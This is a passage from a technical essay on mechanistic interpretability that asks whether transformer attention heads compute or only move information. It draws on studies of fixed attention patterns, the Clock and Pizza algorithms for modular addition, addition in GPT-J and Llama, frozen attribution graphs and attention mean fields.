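| Fix the least variable heads at their average patterns | 2.5% |
| Delete the same heads | 3.0% |
| Fix randomly chosen heads at their average patterns | 3.6% |

Deleting half the heads hurt performance hardly more than fixing their attention patterns, even though a deleted head neither moves information nor computes anything. A small drop in performance from fixing the patterns may therefore only mean that the rest of the model can compensate.

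The heads with stable patterns were mostly in the first four layers. They spread their attention widely, giving 19 per cent of it to the latest 64 tokens, compared with 41 per cent for other heads in the same layers. They resemble the averaging head more than the head that picks a source by content. Fixing their patterns didn't harm retrieval either. After further training on texts with 8 key-value pairs, a model with fixed heads correctly answered 54 per cent of questions about 64 pairs, while an ordinary model correctly answered less than 30 per cent. Unlike in MixiT, most heads in the model with fixed heads still computed their patterns.

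### Two ways to add on a circle

Modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, once seemed to be a clear case of attention doing arithmetic. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes one-layer transformers trained to add two numbers modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, while others had uniform attention, which always averages the two numbers' vectors. In both kinds, training usually arranged the numbers around circles, with $a$ at the point $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$ for some fixed frequency $w$.

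Zhong and colleagues concluded that models with ordinary attention often use an algorithm called the Clock, which earlier researchers had described:

1. Look up the points for $a$ and $b$.
2. Add their angles, using the identity $\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$ and a similar one for the sine.
3. Compare the resulting point with the point for each possible answer $c$. This gives $c$ a logit of $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is highest for the right answer.

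Adding the angles requires multiplying a number from one position by a number from the other. Uniform attention can't do that, but a head that computes its pattern can, because it multiplies values by weights that depend on the text.

They found that models with uniform attention use a different algorithm, which they named the Pizza:

1. Look up the same two points.
2. Average them. The midpoint is $\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$.
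3. Double the midpoint's angle in the MLP, which takes absolute values but no multiplication of the inputs.
4. Compare the result with each possible answer. The logit is $\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c)$.

On a twelve-hour clock, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. The Clock adds these angles to get 390 degrees, which is the same as 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock. The Pizza uses the midpoint of the two points, which is at 15 degrees, and doubling this angle also gives 30 degrees. The Pizza fails for opposite numbers such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle and has no angle. Trained models get around this by using several circles with different frequencies. One model with uniform attention was right 33 per cent of the time with one circle and 91 per cent with three.

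To tell the algorithms apart, Zhong and colleagues measured how similarly the logits respond to the two inputs, since in the Pizza algorithm they respond in the same way to both. The similarity was 99 per cent for a model with uniform attention and 33 per cent for one with ordinary attention. They also checked whether the right answer's logit depends on the distance between $a$ and $b$, which it should do only in the Pizza algorithm. Again the two models differed as expected.

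If this account were right, fixing the pattern would change the algorithm and leave the nonlinear work to the MLP. A reanalysis from December 2025 disputes it. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, examined what the MLP receives in hundreds of trained networks. With either kind of attention, the input to a typical neuron is close to

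$$\cos(wa + \varphi) + \cos(wb + \psi)$$

where $\varphi$ and $\psi$ are constants. This adds a function of $a$ to a function of $b$, and nothing multiplies the two numbers together. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that when the two constants are equal, the inputs to a group of such neurons form a disc of midpoints, as in the Pizza. They found this disc even in a model that the 2023 paper had published as a Clock. Two dimensions explained more than 99 per cent of the variation, just as in the Pizza model.

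They also tested an MLP with no attention layer, which received the vectors for $a$ and $b$ side by side. It scored as more Clock-like than most models with ordinary attention on both of the 2023 measures. A Clock-like score therefore doesn't show that attention multiplied anything.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that uniform and learned attention implement the same algorithm, but they report some differences in their appendices. Models with the two kinds of attention differed noticeably in how symmetrically their logits responded to the inputs. With learned attention, a few neurons also received a term that depends directly on the sum, which suggests attention was acting as a weak nonlinearity. The learned heads could have multiplied their inputs, but they mostly averaged them, so for this task the claim that attention only mixes its inputs linearly is nearly right.

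### Adding numbers in language models

In language models trained on ordinary text, MLPs also seem to do most of the computation for addition. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studies GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model that correctly answers about 80 per cent of sums of two numbers below 100. GPT-J represents a number as a point on a helix, which combines a straight line for the number's size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100.

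They copied the outputs of individual heads from a run on one sum into a run on another, and ranked the heads by how much this restored the first sum's answer. The top 20 of the 448 heads accounted for 84 per cent of the effect of all of them:

- Eleven heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, attend to the two numbers and carry their helices to the last position, mainly for later MLPs to use.
- Five heads, mostly in layers 24 to 26, attend to the last position itself and pass on the result, which MLPs have already produced.
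- Four heads in layers 15 to 18 are mixed. They read the two numbers and the partly formed result, and write all three.

The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 read mainly from the helices for the two numbers, and their outputs increasingly match the helix for the sum. Later MLPs turn this helix into the answer. Of the top heads, only the four mixed ones could be helping to create the sum.

This is good evidence for the usual division of labour, though the split of 11, 5 and 4 depends partly on the method. Kantamneni and Tegmark tried to label as few heads as possible "mixed", and stopped when the simplified heads kept almost 80 per cent of the original 20 heads' effect. The five heads that carry the result also read from the same position they write to, so they move nothing between positions.

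Kantamneni and Tegmark call GPT-J's method the Clock, but they couldn't isolate the step that creates the sum. Doubling the angle of a midpoint, as in the Pizza method, would also produce circles for the sum, so the name isn't evidence that attention multiplies anything in GPT-J.

#### Two layers of transfer in Llama

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, tested how little attention Llama-3-8B needs for sums of three numbers. They changed its 32 layers in three stages:

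1. For the first 15 layers, they replaced each position's residual stream with its average over other sums that have the same token there. The averages preserve the fact that the text is a sum, but contain nothing about the other numbers in this particular one.
2. For the next two layers, the last position could attend to every position. The others could attend only to themselves and to the marker at the start of the text.
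3. For the remaining 15 layers, the last position was also limited to itself and the start marker.

The restricted model solved 99.5 per cent of the sums that the full model got right. It did less well on sums of two numbers (85 per cent) and on products (71 per cent). In the full model, blocking the last position's attention to the other tokens in only the first of the two transfer layers greatly reduced accuracy on every task. Accuracy stayed above 95 per cent with 59 of the 64 heads in those two layers removed. Three of the five remaining heads each attended to a different one of the three numbers.

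Similar restrictions worked less well in other settings. With seven or eight transfer layers, GPT-J and Pythia kept only 60 to 65 per cent of their correct additions. Llama kept almost none when the sum was part of a story about cookies or a line of Python. A formula puts its numbers in predictable places, but in a story the model must first identify which quantities to add, and that may require attention between the earlier tokens.

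The experiment also restricts where heads can attend, but it doesn't fix their patterns, so heads in the two transfer layers still compute their attention weights. A constant pattern might work equally well for sums in this format, but Mamidanna and colleagues didn't test one.

The evidence for a strict division of labour has another gap, because each head can still attend to its own position and the start marker after the transfer. Huben and Morris used almost the same arrangement to make an attention head implement an MLP neuron. Mamidanna and colleagues kept the start marker available because blocking attention to it was "devastating" to performance. The experiment doesn't rule out that some trained heads compute, though all of them may use the marker only to avoid writing anything.

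### What frozen attribution graphs leave out

An attribution graph traces a model's answer to one prompt back through its features to the words of the prompt. The graphs published on the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2025 freeze the attention patterns at their values from that prompt. Unlike the freezes described above, this can't by itself make the answer worse, because the heads use the same attention weights they would have computed without the freeze. However, the graph doesn't explain how the model computed those weights.

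Such a graph treats the attention weights as constants, so it doesn't show which features made them large or small. For example, when $a$ equals $b$, the small head that tests for equality reads a value of 1 with a weight of 0.982. The graph would trace the output back to that 1, which is the same for every input, and would not include $a$ or $b$.

How much this matters depends on the prompt. For "Aunt Sally", the graph leaves out only how the heads found the earlier "Sally". For a multiple-choice question, it traces the letter B back to option B, but it would have traced C back to option C in the same way, so it doesn't show how the model chose. When the model has to check a statement, even the source is uninformative, because Haiku's "Yes" and "No" about the banana's colour both draw on "banana". The graph doesn't show why different heads attend to it. QK attribution was designed to fill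 these gaps.

A graph of this kind can't be evidence that attention only moved information, because the method assumes that attention is a fixed linear map. A missing explanation doesn't show that the heads did more than move information, either. In the "Aunt Sally" example, the missing part is a search that still serves to fetch a name.

### How much token types predict

An average pattern can also take account of which tokens are in the text. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, measured how much attention each head gives on average from one type of token to another, such as from "was" to "October". Call this average $W_{st}$ for a reading token $s$ and a source token $t$, and let $\mu_t$ be the average vector that the head writes for $t$. If no token occurs twice in the text, the prediction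 for the head's output is

$$\hat z = \sum_t \hat A_t\, \mu_t, \qquad \hat A_t = \frac{W_{st}}{\sum_{t'} W_{st'}}$$

where the sums run over the tokens in the text. If the head actually gives token $t$ a weight of $A_t$ and writes $\mu_t^*$ for it, its output differs from the prediction by

$$\sum_t (A_t - \hat A_t)\,\mu_t + \sum_t A_t\,(\mu_t^* - \mu_t)$$

This separates unusual attention from unusual content. The term with $A_t - \hat A_t$ is zero if the head's attention matches the pattern predicted from its averages, and the other term is zero if the context hasn't changed what the head writes for each token.

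Early in training, averages of this kind account for almost all of what attention does. Adler and colleagues replaced every head with its average behaviour in Pythia models of three sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. At first, this didn't change the loss on real text. Around the time induction heads form, the altered models began to do worse than the originals, and the gap kept growing.

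Adler and colleagues ranked the heads in trained models by how far they typically depart from the prediction. Heads that earlier work had linked to learning from examples in the prompt clustered near the top. The departures also contain information about the task. Adding the top heads' departures to a new prompt made a model carry out the task about as well as when the heads were chosen by causal tests, which take much more computation.

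However, a high rank doesn't show that a head computes its pattern in any interesting sense, because heads that attend by position also ranked high. A previous-token head follows a fixed rule and is the standard example of a head that only moves information. Yet token types predict its attention poorly, because they don't indicate which token comes just before the current one.

A low rank doesn't show that a head only moves information either, because $W_{st}$ depends on both tokens and can include the result of comparing them. Suppose the small head that tests for equality reads a different token for each value of $a$ and $b$, with all combinations equally common. Its average weight on the null position is 0.5, so the formula predicts an output of 0.66 when $a$ and $b$ are equal and 0.03 when they differ. The true outputs are 0.98 and 0.02. Token types predict most of what this head does,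 even though its output is the result of a comparison.
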